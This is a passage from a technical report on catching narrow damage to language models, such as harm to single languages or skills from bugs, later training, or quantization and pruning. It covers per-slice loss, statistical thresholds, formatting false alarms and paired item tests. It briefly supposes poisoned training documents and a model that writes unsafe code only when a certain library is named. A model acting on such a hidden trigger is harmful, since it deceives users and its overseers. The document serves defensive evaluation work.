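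The results also do not show why the loss missed the damage. Wikipedia articles may contain little that exercises the skills needed for children's stories and pronoun puzzles. But dilution could explain the result equally well. A 1 percent margin in perplexity is about 0.01 nats, so the loss could rise by one nat on 1 percent of the tokens and stay within the margin. In that case, a finer breakdown of the same text might have found the damage, whereas in OlmPool a finer breakdown did not.

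### The SmolLM3 bug

Hugging Face had the same problem as the Argonne team when it trained SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters. The loss curve looked reasonable on its own. The model was too large for a single processor under the team's setup, so the software split its weights between two, a technique called tensor parallelism. Each processor should have used its own random seed to generate its share of the starting weights, but a bug gave both the same seed. The two shares therefore began with correlated values, and the model learned less efficiently.

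For two days, the loss kept falling, benchmark scores kept rising, and there was no sign of a problem in the logs. After about one trillion tokens, Hugging Face compared the model with saved versions of its predecessor, SmolLM2, from the same point in training. SmolLM2 was doing better, even though it had only 1.7 billion parameters and a weaker data mix.

The team had no good reference for the loss. Its earlier trials of the 3-billion-parameter model had also used tensor parallelism, so comparing against them could not reveal a problem with it. SmolLM2 had been trained without tensor parallelism, but its tokenizer and data were different, which makes losses per token hard to compare. The team could compare benchmark scores directly, and it had saved enough versions of SmolLM2 to do so.

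To confirm the cause, the team trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with the SmolLM3 setup twice, once with tensor parallelism and once without. The model trained with tensor parallelism had consistently higher loss and lower benchmark scores. Giving each processor a different seed removed both differences. The team had found and fixed the bug within a day of noticing the gap, but it restarted the main run from the beginning. At the run's average speed, the discarded trillion tokens took about 20,000 hours of processor time.

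This damage was general and raised the average loss, so comparing the loss with that of a healthy run of the same model would have revealed it without any benchmarks. The case shows why a reference run should not share the code under suspicion, but it gives little evidence about whether general benchmarks would catch damage to a single skill.

### Damage from later training

SmolLM3 later suffered narrow damage. After pretraining and long-context training, the team trained it on about 140 billion tokens of worked reasoning, then on conversations and on pairs of better and worse answers. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) reports that scores improved in mathematics, science, coding, chat and multilingual tasks, but fell on long-context tests such as RULER. The team traced the decline to the reasoning stage. The answer pairs, none longer than 24,000 tokens, may also have contributed.

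Pretraining had already ended, and most of the test scores had gone up, so an average of them could have hidden the decline. The team found it because it ran a long-context test separately. It then blended the new model's weights, nine to one, with those of an earlier version that was still good at long documents, and this restored the RULER score to the base model's level.

Training after pretraining now accounts for a large part of what models can do. Ivanov compared openly available reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose about 52 percent as fast as those of the best open models (95 percent confidence interval 35 to 75 percent). If that estimate is right, roughly half of recent progress in these models would not show up in their pretraining loss.

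### How well loss predicts downstream performance

There is nevertheless a good case for using loss to measure general ability. Pachocki, who proposed perplexity as a common measure, argues that it should also inform shared safety standards. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger claim, which it calls the "perplexity-capability correspondence". Models with the same pretraining data and the same perplexity should have the same capabilities, even if they differ in size, architecture or tokenizer. Lourie and colleagues take this finding from earlier work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues and assume it in their experiments.

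Benchmark results can also be predictable. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that the logarithm of benchmark accuracy follows a simple power law in training compute when the ratio of training tokens to parameters is fixed. Loss also follows a power law in training compute, so loss and accuracy should improve together across models trained at the same ratio.

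Performance on individual tasks is less predictable. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing data on pretraining loss and task performance and found a close fit to a linear trend in only 39 percent of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could change the trend completely. Lourie and Cho worked on both papers, and the later one cites the 39 percent figure. They hold that equal loss implies equal capabilities, even when nobody can predict those capabilities.

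Predicting a model's average score across many tasks is also much easier than predicting its score on each one. Suppose a team can use the loss to predict the average score on a suite of 50 tests to within half a point. If the score on one test falls by 20 points and the others stay the same, the average falls by only 0.4 points. That drop is within the prediction's margin of error, so the team could miss serious damage to one ability.

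Loss can also predict scores well across a wide range of models yet miss differences between two similar ones. Studies of scaling often compare models that differ enormously in size and training, so nearly every score rises as loss falls. Suppose scores on some task have a standard deviation of 15 points across such a range, and loss predicts them with an R² of 0.95. The prediction errors then have a standard deviation of about 3.4 points, so two models with identical loss could easily differ by 5 points. That difference hardly matters to someone studying progress over several years, but it could be the entire effect of a code change.

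The condition that the data stay the same also excludes many of the faults a checker worries about, such as a filter that drops Tamil pages or a set of poisoned documents, because these change the data. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) reports that models trained with the same computing power on different data performed differently on tests of common sense and reasoning. It attributes the difficulty of predicting such results partly to the ordinary average loss, which gives every token equal weight.

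OlmPool is a harder case for the correspondence, because its models did train on the same data. Given the models' similar losses, Lourie and Cho would expect their similar scores on short benchmarks but not their different long-context scores. The simplest way to reconcile OlmPool with the correspondence is to limit the correspondence to abilities used in predicting the pretraining text, although OlmPool tests only one ability outside that limit.

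Even for abilities that pretraining loss does measure, averaging the loss over tokens discards information. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to forecast task scores from the losses on individual tokens and the model's past scores, whereas standard methods assume that average validation loss is enough to predict every downstream task. A checker can compare these token losses directly between a suspect model and a trusted one.

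## Measuring loss separately for each domain, language and token type

Averaging the loss separately for each slice (a domain, language or token type) keeps the other data from diluting a change in that slice, so a one-nat rise in loss on Tamil shows up in full in the Tamil average. The evaluator has to choose the slices, gather clean held-out text for each, keep the tokenizer and text format constant, score every checkpoint (a saved version of the model), compare the scores with those of a reference run, and set an alarm threshold.

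Measuring loss separately for each domain takes little computation. Paloma's 546 domains hold about 100,000 tokens each, or 55 million in all. Scoring a token takes about a third of the computation of training on it, so a full pass takes about as much computation as half a training step in the K2 Team's largest run. Setting a threshold for raising an alarm is harder, because checking 546 domains creates 546 chances of a false alarm. The format of the text is also hard to account for, and it has produced convincing false alarms in real training runs.

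### Paloma's guidelines

Paloma's domains include the top 100 subreddits (discussion groups on the site Reddit) and the top 100 programming languages. Magnusson and colleagues set five guidelines for comparing models on them:

- **Clean training data.** Remove any training document that shares a paragraph with the test text.
- **Training order.** Train the models on the same documents in the same order.
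- **Sample size.** Score repeated samples of several sizes (Magnusson and colleagues drew 20 of each) and pick a size at which the scores vary little.
- **Vocabulary.** Use the same tokenizer for every model, or else compare bits per byte.
- **Format.** Score each document on its own, and cut documents that are too long for the model into pieces that do not overlap.

Only the people who train a model can clean its data or keep the data in the same order across runs. Using the same order does little to reduce the differences between runs, as the seed experiments showed, but it rules out data order as the cause of a difference.

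The loss on 100,000 tokens is still fairly noisy. In measurements by Ajroldi and colleagues, the losses of single sequences of about 4,096 tokens had a standard deviation of about 0.29 nats. A slice of 100,000 tokens contains about 24 such sequences, so one model's loss on it would have a standard error of about 0.06 nats. If two models are evaluated on the same text and their losses have a correlation of 0.99, the standard error of the difference falls to about 0.008 nats. These figures come from mixed text, and losses within a single domain may vary less.

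### Choosing the slices

The easiest way to slice the text is by source metadata, meaning the website, collection or file type that each text came from. Most of Paloma's domains are defined this way. But a text's source is only a rough guide to its content. Tables of children's drug doses might appear in a web crawl, a medical forum and a collection of papers, and the other text in each slice would dilute any increase in loss on the tables.

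Paloma covers only English and code, so measuring loss on Tamil or Yoruba requires other text. *Going Deeper With Memories* (2026) reports bits per byte for English, German, Arabic, Hindi, Bengali, Thai, Vietnamese and Swahili, and their equal-weight average. The text comes from FLORES, which has the same sentences in many languages, so the subject matter doesn't vary between them. But the sentences are isolated, which makes them a poor test of how a model handles longer documents.

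Several newer test sets follow Paloma's approach with more recent text but in less detail. *Byte Language Models* (2026) uses the small held-out set from the training of OLMo 3, a recent open model. The set's 18,523 documents come from much the same kinds of source as Paloma's, including web pages, books, research papers, Reddit and code. Uncheatable Eval's *LLM Compression Leaderboard (Base Model)* scores models on 14 sources of newly written text, among them code, papers, BBC news and fan fiction. One of the 14 is non-English Wikipedia. Loss on this combined slice is enough to identify a model that knows little besides English, but averaging across the languages would dilute damage to Tamil alone, much as an overall average does.

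Loss can also be measured by type of text across all documents. *Model Perplexity Gap Finder*, a design note from the open project Marin, proposes a tool that sorts losses into categories: words, numbers, web addresses, punctuation, characters outside the basic English set, and several kinds of blank space. To compare models with different tokenizers, the tool would spread each token's loss evenly over the bytes it covers. Sorting by type can expose damage that affects a small part of every document, such as worse prediction of digits. Rare words are also worth measuring separately, because Paloma's vocabulary results showed that the loss on them can rise while the average loss falls.

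Automatic clustering can suggest slices that nobody thought to name. A program represents each document as a list of numbers, groups documents with similar numbers, and computes the change in loss for each group. The numbers can describe the document's content, or they can be the losses of many different models on it. Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto (2024), in *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations*, recorded the losses of 90 public models on 9,841 web domains and plotted the domains so that those with similar losses were close together. The languages formed clearly separate clusters, and English contained smaller clusters for luxury goods, legal services, academic research and funeral homes.

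Someone who searches for the worst cluster will always find one, even when comparing two healthy models. One remedy is to find the clusters using half of the documents and then test only the suspicious ones on the other half.

To test long-range recall, evaluators can measure loss on only the tokens that depend on distant text. They can find these tokens by scoring long documents twice with a trusted model, once with all the earlier text and once with only the nearest few thousand tokens, and keeping the tokens whose loss is much lower with all the earlier text. They should not use the suspect model for this selection, because if it has lost its long-range recall, distant text won't lower its loss and the tokens that would reveal the damage will be left out. LongPPL, the measure that tracked long-context scores in OlmPool, counts only tokens that depend on distant text.

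### Clean text and a fixed measure

Contaminated held-out text can hide damage, because a model may still predict a passage it has memorised after losing the ability to predict others like it. Marin discovered late in the training of its 32-billion-parameter model that material from GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, had entered the training mix through a cached bundle of data. Uncheatable Eval avoids this problem by using text from the past week or two, which is too new to be in the training data of released models. People checking for damage can do the same if they test both models on the same batch, since using a different batch for each would bring back the sampling noise that a paired comparison removes.

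Online datasets can also change without notice, so Marin's *Perplexity Gap Analysis*, the manual for the finished tool, recommends pinning each one to a fixed version. By default, the tool scores at most 256 documents per slice and 32 kilobytes of each document. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) explains that the usual text encoding takes about one byte for an English letter, two for an Arabic letter, and three for a Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Hindi character. The limit therefore allows about 33,000 characters of English but only about 11,000 of Hindi. For the same reason, a model that scores fewer bits per byte on Hindi than on English is not necessarily better at Hindi, so it is safer to compare two models on the same language.

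Lower perplexity is better, but perplexity per token can reverse the ranking of two models when their tokenizers differ. *Evaluating Dedicated Monolingual and Joint Multilingual Causal Models for Dravidian Languages* (2026) compares four single-language models with one model trained on all four languages.

| Language | Perplexity, single-language model | Perplexity, joint model | Bits per byte, single-language model | Bits per byte, joint model |
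|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu | 42.34 | 39.70 | 0.373 | 0.409 |
| Tamil | 50.80 | 43.98 | 0.359 | 0.385 |
| Kannada | 52.13 | 53.39 | 0.382 | 0.430 |
| Malayalam | 30.64 | 37.81 | 0.315 | 0.361 |

The joint model has lower perplexity than the single-language models on Telugu and Tamil, but it needs more bits per byte on all four languages. The figures imply that an average Tamil token covered about 15.8 bytes in the single-language model and 14.2 in the joint one, so the joint model had less text to predict at each step. Perplexity alone would therefore have made a 7 percent higher loss per byte on Tamil look like an improvement.

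### Comparing checkpoints

The checker next scores matching checkpoints from the suspect and reference runs on each slice and subtracts one loss from the other. Checkpoints match only if they come from the same point in the training schedule and were saved in the same way. Marin kept a running average of the weights while training its 8-billion-parameter model. On a sample of English web pages, the loss with the averaged weights was consistently about 0.015 bits per byte lower than with the current weights. At 4.4 bytes per token, that is about 0.046 nats per token, several times the variation between seeds in the experiments described earlier. Comparing averaged weights from one run with current weights from another could therefore raise false alarms on most slices or hide real damage.

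It is also normal for loss to rise on a few slices. Magnusson and colleagues found domains on which it rose as training continued. A rise since the last checkpoint is therefore weak evidence of a fault unless the reference run shows no such rise.

Many teams also want one summary figure, which can weight each slice by its number of tokens, as the ordinary average does, or weight all slices equally. The Paloma model with a perplexity of 391,171 on one sample of scientific papers had a perplexity of 14 on similar papers, a difference of 10.2 nats. With 546 domains, this sample raises the equal-weight average by 10.2 / 546, or 0.019 nats. If the sample held 0.01 percent of the tokens, it would raise the ordinary average by only 0.001 nats.

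A checker should average the losses rather than the perplexities, because that single sample would add 716 to the mean perplexity of the 546 domains and hide any other change. The model's loss on the sample was 12.9 nats, which is worse than blind guessing. Ignorance of science would not produce a loss that high. The model must have strongly expected something else, which suggests that something in the format of the text misled it.

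An average that weights every slice equally can still hide a large difference on one of them. Uncheatable Eval gives the size of each text after compression with the model as a percentage of its original size, so lower is better. LFM3-1.7B and SmolLM2-1.7B have almost identical equal-weight averages over only 14 slices, 8.712 and 8.715. But on non-English Wikipedia, LFM3 scores 8.830 and SmolLM2 scores 13.082, which is 48 percent higher. SmolLM2 offsets this with lower scores on other slices, such as C++ code, where it scores 4.560 and LFM3 scores 5.651.

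Checking a model for narrow damage also requires that model's own loss on each slice. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) uses seven broad slices of Paloma to check whether fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) harmed a set of models. On every slice, at least one fine-tuned version had a lower loss than the original. This is reasonable evidence that the method does no general harm, but someone about to release one of those versions would need to see that version's loss on all seven slices.

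### How many slices are really different

Hundreds of slices can provide much less information than hundreds of independent measurements. Thrush and colleagues found two strong patterns in the losses of 90 models on 9,841 domains. One was related to the domain's language and the other to its average loss, or how hard its text is to predict. The mean loss over all domains predicted the models' rankings on eight benchmarks with an R² between 0.75 and 0.92. Choosing and weighting the domains to suit each benchmark raised R² by less than 0.04.

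A few slices would therefore measure general progress almost as well as thousands. They may not be enough to detect damage, because the 90 models differ in ordinary ways, such as size and training data. A bug that harms only Tamil would produce a pattern that may not occur in any of them. The data also could not have revealed many rare patterns, because 90 models can show at most 90 independent ones, however many domains the table includes.

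The correlations are still useful. If a slice's loss normally rises and falls with its neighbours' losses, those losses can be used to predict it, and an unexpected gap between the predicted and measured loss is worth investigating. Unusual training data can also cause such gaps. When Thrush and colleagues predicted benchmark results from losses, many of the models with poorly predicted results had trained on atypical data, such as multilingual text, code or GPT-4 output.

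### A threshold for 546 slices

If a team tests each slice at the 5 percent level, a healthy slice will set off a false alarm one time in 20. With 546 healthy slices, that is about 27 false alarms per check on average (546 × 0.05), enough that the team would soon stop investigating them.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 percent significance level by the number of tests. A slice then raises an alarm only if its p-value is below 0.05 / 546, or about 0.00009. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5 percent, whether or not the slices are correlated. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the threshold rises from 1.64 standard deviations to 3.74.

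In a hypothetical example, the losses of five healthy reference runs on a typical slice have a standard deviation of 0.01 nats. The difference between a new healthy run's loss and the mean of those five then has a standard deviation of 0.01 × √(1 + 1/5), or about 0.011 nats.

| Rule | Threshold, in standard deviations | Rise in slice loss that sets off an alarm, in nats | Expected false alarms if all slices are healthy |
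|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent test on each slice | 1.64 | 0.018 | 27 |
| Bonferroni, 546 slices | 3.74 | 0.041 | 0.05 |
| Bonferroni, 546 slices at 20 checkpoints | 4.44 | 0.049 | 0.05 over all 20 |
| Bonferroni, 546 slices, noise estimated from the five runs | 13.3 | 0.146 | 0.05 |

The correction makes damage only slightly harder to detect if the team knows the noise on each slice well. A rise of 0.055 nats would have a 90 percent chance of crossing the 0.041 threshold. On a slice with 0.05 percent of the tokens, that rise increases the ordinary average by less than 0.00003 nats.

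Estimating the noise from five runs raises the threshold much more, to 13.3 standard deviations under Student's t distribution. The threshold has to be this high because the five losses on some slices will lie very close together by chance, making an ordinary rise look enormous. It would still easily catch a one-nat rise, but not subtle damage. Pooling the noise estimates from similar slices, such as all the subreddits, lowers the threshold. Fluctuations between a run's last few checkpoints may provide an estimate with less compute, if Heineman and colleagues' result for benchmark scores also holds for loss. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) plots the results on seven Paloma sources separately for each seed, so readers can see how the noise differs between sources.

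A team that can tolerate a few false alarms may prefer the Benjamini–Hochberg method. For each slice, the checker calculates the probability that noise alone would produce a rise at least as large, then sorts the slices from lowest probability to highest. It finds the last slice whose probability is at most 0.05 × *k* / 546, where *k* is the slice's position in the list, and raises an alarm for that slice and every slice before it. If the slices are independent, on average no more than 5 percent of the alarms will be false. If ten slices raise alarms, the tenth must have risen by at least about 3.1 standard deviations, instead of 3.74.

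When slices are correlated, the expected number of false alarms is still 27, but they cluster in certain runs. A slight change in the whole model can push a hundred slices over the alarm threshold in one healthy run, while the next run has almost none. Subtracting the median change across all slices removes much of this shared change. The checker should also report the median, because a fault that harms every slice would raise it.

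### False alarms from formatting

Correcting for multiple tests reduces false alarms caused by chance, but it does not filter out rises in loss that are real and repeatable yet have little to do with what the model can do.

While training its 8-billion-parameter model, the Marin team kept the learning rate high for most of the run and lowered it briefly at regular intervals, which usually reduces the loss. At step 200,000, the team lengthened these periods of lower learning rate from 1,000 steps to 2,000. The loss fell on web pages, Wikipedia and scientific papers, as the team expected, but rose markedly on several other Paloma domains, including the 100 subreddits, the forum 4chan and a collection of tweets in African American English.

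The loss rose in some Paloma domains because their texts always ended with a space character, and Marin's training texts did not. The longer breaks lowered the probability the model gave to a final space, which raised the loss on that one character. On a chart, this looked as though the model was getting worse at informal English and a minority dialect. Loss in most of the affected domains began to fall again after the initial jump.

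This effect is much larger in short texts. Suppose the probability of the final space falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, which adds 4.6 nats to the loss on that token. In a tweet of 25 tokens, the average loss rises by 0.18 nats, well over every threshold in the table. In an article of 1,000 tokens, it rises by less than 0.005 nats.

Later in the same run, the loss on C4, a set of English web pages, rose sharply after the team changed the training data. It fell when they made a similar change with different data. Marin attributes both movements to differences in formatting but did not investigate the rise. There is some support for this explanation, since the model scored slightly higher at the time than the comparable Olmo 2 model on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. That result doesn't rule out damage to the model's handling of some kinds of web pages.

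Öncel, Bethge and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptation Odyssey in LLMs*, found a similar problem when they gave finished models more training. They further trained five models, from GPT-2 Small to the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, each on a single subject area, and measured perplexity on held-out text from that area. Extra training always helped on scientific papers but tended to make predictions worse on Wikipedia topics. For some topics, the loss rose even on passages the model had seen at the start of the extra training.

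To find out why, Öncel and colleagues broke down the loss of one model, OLMo-1B, by token on 128 passages of 4,096 tokens each. The model became much worse at predicting line breaks, which are very common, whatever subject it was trained on. They attribute most of the rise in perplexity to a few such tokens, which are unrelated to any subject.

This is a weaker case than Marin's because nobody identified the cause. Öncel and colleagues chose the 20 domains with the largest changes for each experiment, so the typical effect is probably smaller. They also didn't test whether the models had become worse at any task. The models' predictions of ordinary words changed too. After training on particle physics, the model predicted "asymptotic" and "projections" better, but "specifically" and "string" worse.

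*PLLuM* (2025) describes a Polish language model whose perplexity on news and scientific articles rose slightly after it learned to follow instructions. The paper attributes the rise to the missing chat template, the markers that separate a user's messages from the model's replies. This explanation may well be right, but it is untested, and a slight decline in the model's Polish could also cause such a rise.

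### Telling a formatting artefact from damage

A checker can separate the two with a few experiments, starting with the cheapest:

1. Split the rise by type of token. Multiply each type's share of the slice by the rise in its loss. If final spaces or line breaks account for nearly all of it, formatting is the likely cause.
2. Read the documents with the largest rises. Marin's tool saves a list of them. A shared ending, header or template is easy to spot by eye.
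3. Correct the format and score both models again. In Marin's case, this would mean removing the final spaces. If the gap between the models closes, the format caused it. Simply leaving the odd tokens out of the average is quicker, but an odd token in the middle of a text can also disturb the predictions that follow it.
4. Add the same feature to a healthy slice, for instance by putting a space at the end of every Wikipedia article. If the loss rises there too, the effect comes from the format and not from the subject.
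5. Give both models a task from the affected slice, such as summarising a thread or answering a question in the dialect, and compare the results.

Damage can affect a model's ability to predict formatting. Line breaks and leading spaces determine what a Python program does, so a model that predicts them badly will write broken code. An engineer who doesn't read Yoruba may mistake its accents for a detail of text processing. A checker who corrects a slice should therefore keep the original version and continue scoring both, so that the correction removes the false alarm without hiding a later fault in the same characters.

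### Damage that sliced loss misses

The dilution formula also applies within each slice. If tables of children's drug doses make up 1 percent of a medical slice, a one-nat rise on those tables raises the slice's loss by 0.01 nats, about a quarter of the 0.041-nat threshold. The checker would have to think of the tables in advance and give them their own slice. Clustering can help if the tables form a distinct group, but only if the collected text includes them.

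Splitting the loss by domain, language or token type cannot reveal behaviour that the held-out text never triggers. For example, a model might write unsafe code only when a request mentions a certain software library. Adding ordinary text about the library to the held-out set might not help, because the model could predict that text well and still write unsafe code on request.

Loss on one slice of the data can improve while the model gets worse at tasks. The Marin team tested several data mixtures in short experiments before choosing one for a late stage of its training run. Adding a large share of high-quality text, such as Wikipedia and scientific papers, consistently lowered the loss on held-out text of the same kind, but general task performance fell. The team attributes this to a lack of multiple-choice questions and similar exercises in such text, which are more common on the broader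 web. Scores recovered after the team added FLAN, a collection of worked tasks, to the mixture.

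## Testing skills and languages before and after a change

A model can predict a kind of text well and still do badly at tasks, so a checker also has to give it tasks before and after a change and compare the answers. Because nobody can test every skill in every language, it helps to know where damage tends to occur.

Compressed models are useful for studying narrow damage because the engineer knows exactly what changed, the original model is still available for comparison, and researchers have measured the effects language by language. The two common compression methods are quantization, which rounds each weight to one of a small number of values so that it takes up fewer bits, and pruning, which sets a share of the weights to zero.

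### Older compressed models

An average score can stay almost the same while some languages get much worse. In *What Do Compressed Multilingual Machine Translation Models Forget?*, Mohammadshahi, Nikoulina and colleagues (2022) compressed M2M-100, a translation model with 12 billion parameters, and tested it in 3,763 language directions. Quantizing it from 32 bits to 8 lowered its average spBLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation, from 22.44 to 22.31. Scores fell sharply in some directions and improved in others, so the gains and losses partly cancelled in the average.

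Some of the failed translations were in the wrong language, and others had nothing to do with the source. After pruning, for example, an Asturian sentence about traffic flow became a remark about the earliest inhabitants of a place. Quantization rarely caused such failures. Mohammadshahi and colleagues counted 268 sentences whose translations became drastically worse after quantization, compared with 10,314 after pruning 45 percent of the weights. The test must have contained over three million sentences.

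Pruning did far more harm to BLOOM-7b1, a multilingual language model with 7 billion parameters. *Multilingual Brain Surgeon* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) removed half of the model's weights with Wanda, a method that runs sample text, called calibration text, through the model and removes the weights that contribute least to processing it. If the calibration text is all in English, weights that matter mainly for Gujarati contribute little, so Wanda is likely to remove them.

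| Test text | Perplexity before | Perplexity after, English calibration | Rise | Rise with multilingual calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 13.68 | 15.67 | 15% | 14% |
| Chinese (simplified) | 23.70 | 34.75 | 47% | 12% |
| Swahili | 34.35 | 145.54 | 324% | 58% |
| Gujarati | 21.52 | 184.62 | 758% | 43% |
| Average of 21 test sets | 20.08 | 64.70 | 222% | 31% |

An engineer who tested only English would have seen a modest drop in quality. The average loss on a mixed-language sample would also have hidden the worst damage. Gujarati's loss rose by 2.15 nats, but Gujarati made up only about 0.085 percent of BLOOM's training text in the 20 languages tested. In a sample with the same proportions, that increase would raise the average loss by only about 0.002 nats.

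The task scores barely showed the damage either. Average accuracy on a set of multilingual tests fell only from 57.6 to 55.4 percent. None of those tests was in Gujarati, Marathi or Nepali, the three languages with the largest rises in perplexity. Swahili's perplexity more than quadrupled, but its score on one two-choice test rose from 51.6 to 54.8 percent. Guessing gets 50 percent on that test, so the original model had almost no measurable ability to lose. A test can reveal damage only if the original model does clearly better than chance on it.

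### Current models

Newer and larger models generally lose less quality when compressed. In *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation*, Marie and Fujita (2025) tested five models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families on translation between English and 55 languages. They scored the translations with COMET, an automatic quality measure. At 4 bits, the two largest models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, rarely lost more than a point. The 8-billion-parameter models were less robust, and their losses depended on the language, the number of bits and the direction of translation.

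| Model and setting | French | Japanese | Bengali | Malayalam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, 4-bit, into English | −0.3 | −1.5 | −7.7 | −9.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 4-bit, from English | −0.4 | −0.8 | −2.3 | −2.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, 2-bit, from English | −2 | −2 | −17 | −17 |

COMET points are not comparable between languages, and Marie and Fujita warn against averaging them, so a drop 30 times as large for Malayalam as for French doesn't mean 30 times as much damage. The same compressed model lost about 2 points when translating into Malayalam and almost 10 when translating out of it, so someone who tested only translation into Malayalam could have missed most of the damage. Even the largest model in the study, Llama-3.3-70B, lost 6.2 points when translating from Zulu into English after compression with one 4-bit method.

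The languages most damaged by quantization may differ from model to model. Soualhi (2026), in *The Multilingual Quantization Tax*, quantized small Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 models to 4 bits and tested them on ten-choice exam questions in eight languages. The larger Gemma model lost 11.4 points in Arabic and 3.9 in Hindi, while the smaller one lost only 0.7 in Arabic. The larger Qwen model lost 2.7 points in Arabic, 7.0 in Swahili and none in English, but both Gemma models lost more than 4 points in English.

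The drop in accuracy also varied by subject. Averaged over models and languages, it was about 7.5 points in chemistry and physics but about 3.7 in law and psychology. Soualhi attributes these patterns to how the models route information between languages, but the experiment did not test this. Even before compression, several scores were at or below the 10 percent expected from guessing. The larger Qwen model started at 3.6 percent in Hindi, probably because it failed to give answers in a valid form. The results are a reason to test each new model, but they are too weak to rank languages by risk.

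Changes in safety behaviour can also vary by language. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) compares five quantization methods and reports that responses to harmful instructions changed more in other languages than in English. But on CrowS-Pairs, a test of stereotypes, results changed more in English than in French.

### When pruning helps

Compression doesn't always hurt the languages with the least data. Ogueji, Ahia and colleagues (2022, *Intriguing Properties of Compression on Multilingual Models*) pruned the older multilingual model mBERT while training it to find names of people, places and organisations in 40 languages. The model scored slightly higher in 26 of the 40 languages with 50 to 70 percent of its weights removed than with none removed. Those 26 included Javanese, Burmese and Yoruba, which had only 100 training sentences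 each. But at higher levels of pruning, scores fell the most in the languages with the least data.

Ahia, Kreutzer and Hooker (2021) found something similar in an earlier study of translation, *The Low-Resource Double Bind*. They trained separate models to translate from English into Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and German. With up to 80 percent of the weights removed, every model kept at least 95 percent of its original score, and the Hausa model scored as well as before or slightly better. Pruned models also did better on text unlike their training data, perhaps because they had memorised less of that data.

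Both studies pruned during training, so the remaining weights could adjust, whereas Zeng and colleagues pruned BLOOM after training and did not train it further. That may explain much of the disagreement between the results, although M2M-100 also improved in some translation directions without further training. Someone checking a model therefore can't assume that a change to its weights will hurt rare languages, or that it will spare them.

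Ahia and colleagues also compared results on two test sets. One contained the sentences that occurred most often across languages, and the other was a random sample. Heavy pruning did more relative harm on the random sample, so a test built from common phrases will tend to underestimate the damage.

### Comparing two models item by item

Because both models answer the same questions, the checker can compare their results on each one. Comparing only the percentage each model gets right is simpler but discards this information. In *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) recommend a paired test for the question-by-question comparison. They adapted it from a method that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947.

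Suppose a model answers the same 200 questions in Tamil before and after a change, and gets 150 right before and 141 right after. The first step is to sort the questions by whether both versions, only the old one, only the new one, or neither got them right.

| | Old model right | Old model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **New model right** | 136 | 5 |
| **New model wrong** | 14 | 45 |

Both models are right or both are wrong on 181 questions, so those questions don't help show which model is better. The other 19 are flips, questions that only one model gets right. The new model gets 5 of the flips right and 14 wrong.

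If the change did no harm overall, each flip is as likely to be a gain as a loss, like the toss of a fair coin. The checker therefore calculates the probability of getting at least 14 heads in 19 tosses. Of the 524,288 possible sequences, 16,664 have at least 14 heads, so the probability, called the p-value, is 0.032. This is below the usual 5 percent threshold, so the checker has reasonable evidence that the new model is worse at Tamil.

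This is the exact one-sided McNemar test. It is exact because it counts the possible outcomes instead of approximating them with a bell curve, and one-sided because it tests only for a decline. Someone who treated 75 percent and 70.5 percent as scores on separate sets of questions would get a p-value of about 0.16 and probably dismiss the drop.

The test assumes the questions are independent. If ten of them concern the same passage, one misreading can change all ten answers, and the p-value will be too small. The checker can avoid this by counting passages instead of questions.

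### Flips without damage

Some answers flip even when nobody has changed the model. Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result, which can change one word and then the rest of the answer. Kübler and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B about 25,000 questions twice with the same command, and 1.3 percent of the answers flipped. Nearly all those flips were in mathematics, where 6.6 percent of the answers flipped. Other hardware or serving software raised the overall rate to as much as 2.8 percent, but the test correctly reported no decline in any of these cases. Reasoning models can be even noisier. Kübler and colleagues cite earlier work in which these models' accuracy varied by up to 9 percent between setups that should have been equivalent.

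A high flip rate is weak evidence of harm. Two 8-bit versions of the same model had almost equal flip rates, 8.7 and 9.0 percent. In the first, gains and losses balanced, so accuracy was unchanged. In the second, losses outnumbered gains by 1,241 to 1,042, and accuracy fell by 0.79 percentage points (p = 0.00002). A rule that rejected any model with more than 5 percent flips would have rejected both.

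The smallest drop in accuracy that Kübler and colleagues report as significant is 0.3 percentage points. They tested Llama-3.3-70B on 20,282 questions with and without storing some of its intermediate results in 8 bits. With 8-bit storage, the model missed 453 questions that it had otherwise answered correctly and correctly answered 395 that it had otherwise missed, which gives a p-value of 0.025.

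That result is some evidence, but not strong evidence. Kübler and colleagues ran three versions of the test and counted a drop as significant if any version gave a p-value below 0.05. A strict correction for three tests would require a p-value below 0.017, which this result doesn't meet. A test with 20,000 questions can reveal a drop of 0.3 points, but by their formula it would miss a true drop of that size about a third of the time.

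### Looking for the worst task

The three versions differ in how they combine tasks. The pooled test puts all the flips together. Fisher's method calculates a p-value for each task and combines the p-values. The max-drop test, which suits narrow damage best, picks the task with the strongest evidence of a decline. It then simulates the flips in every task as coin tosses, thousands of times, and counts how often chance produces a worst task as bad as the real one. This corrects for having picked the worst result.

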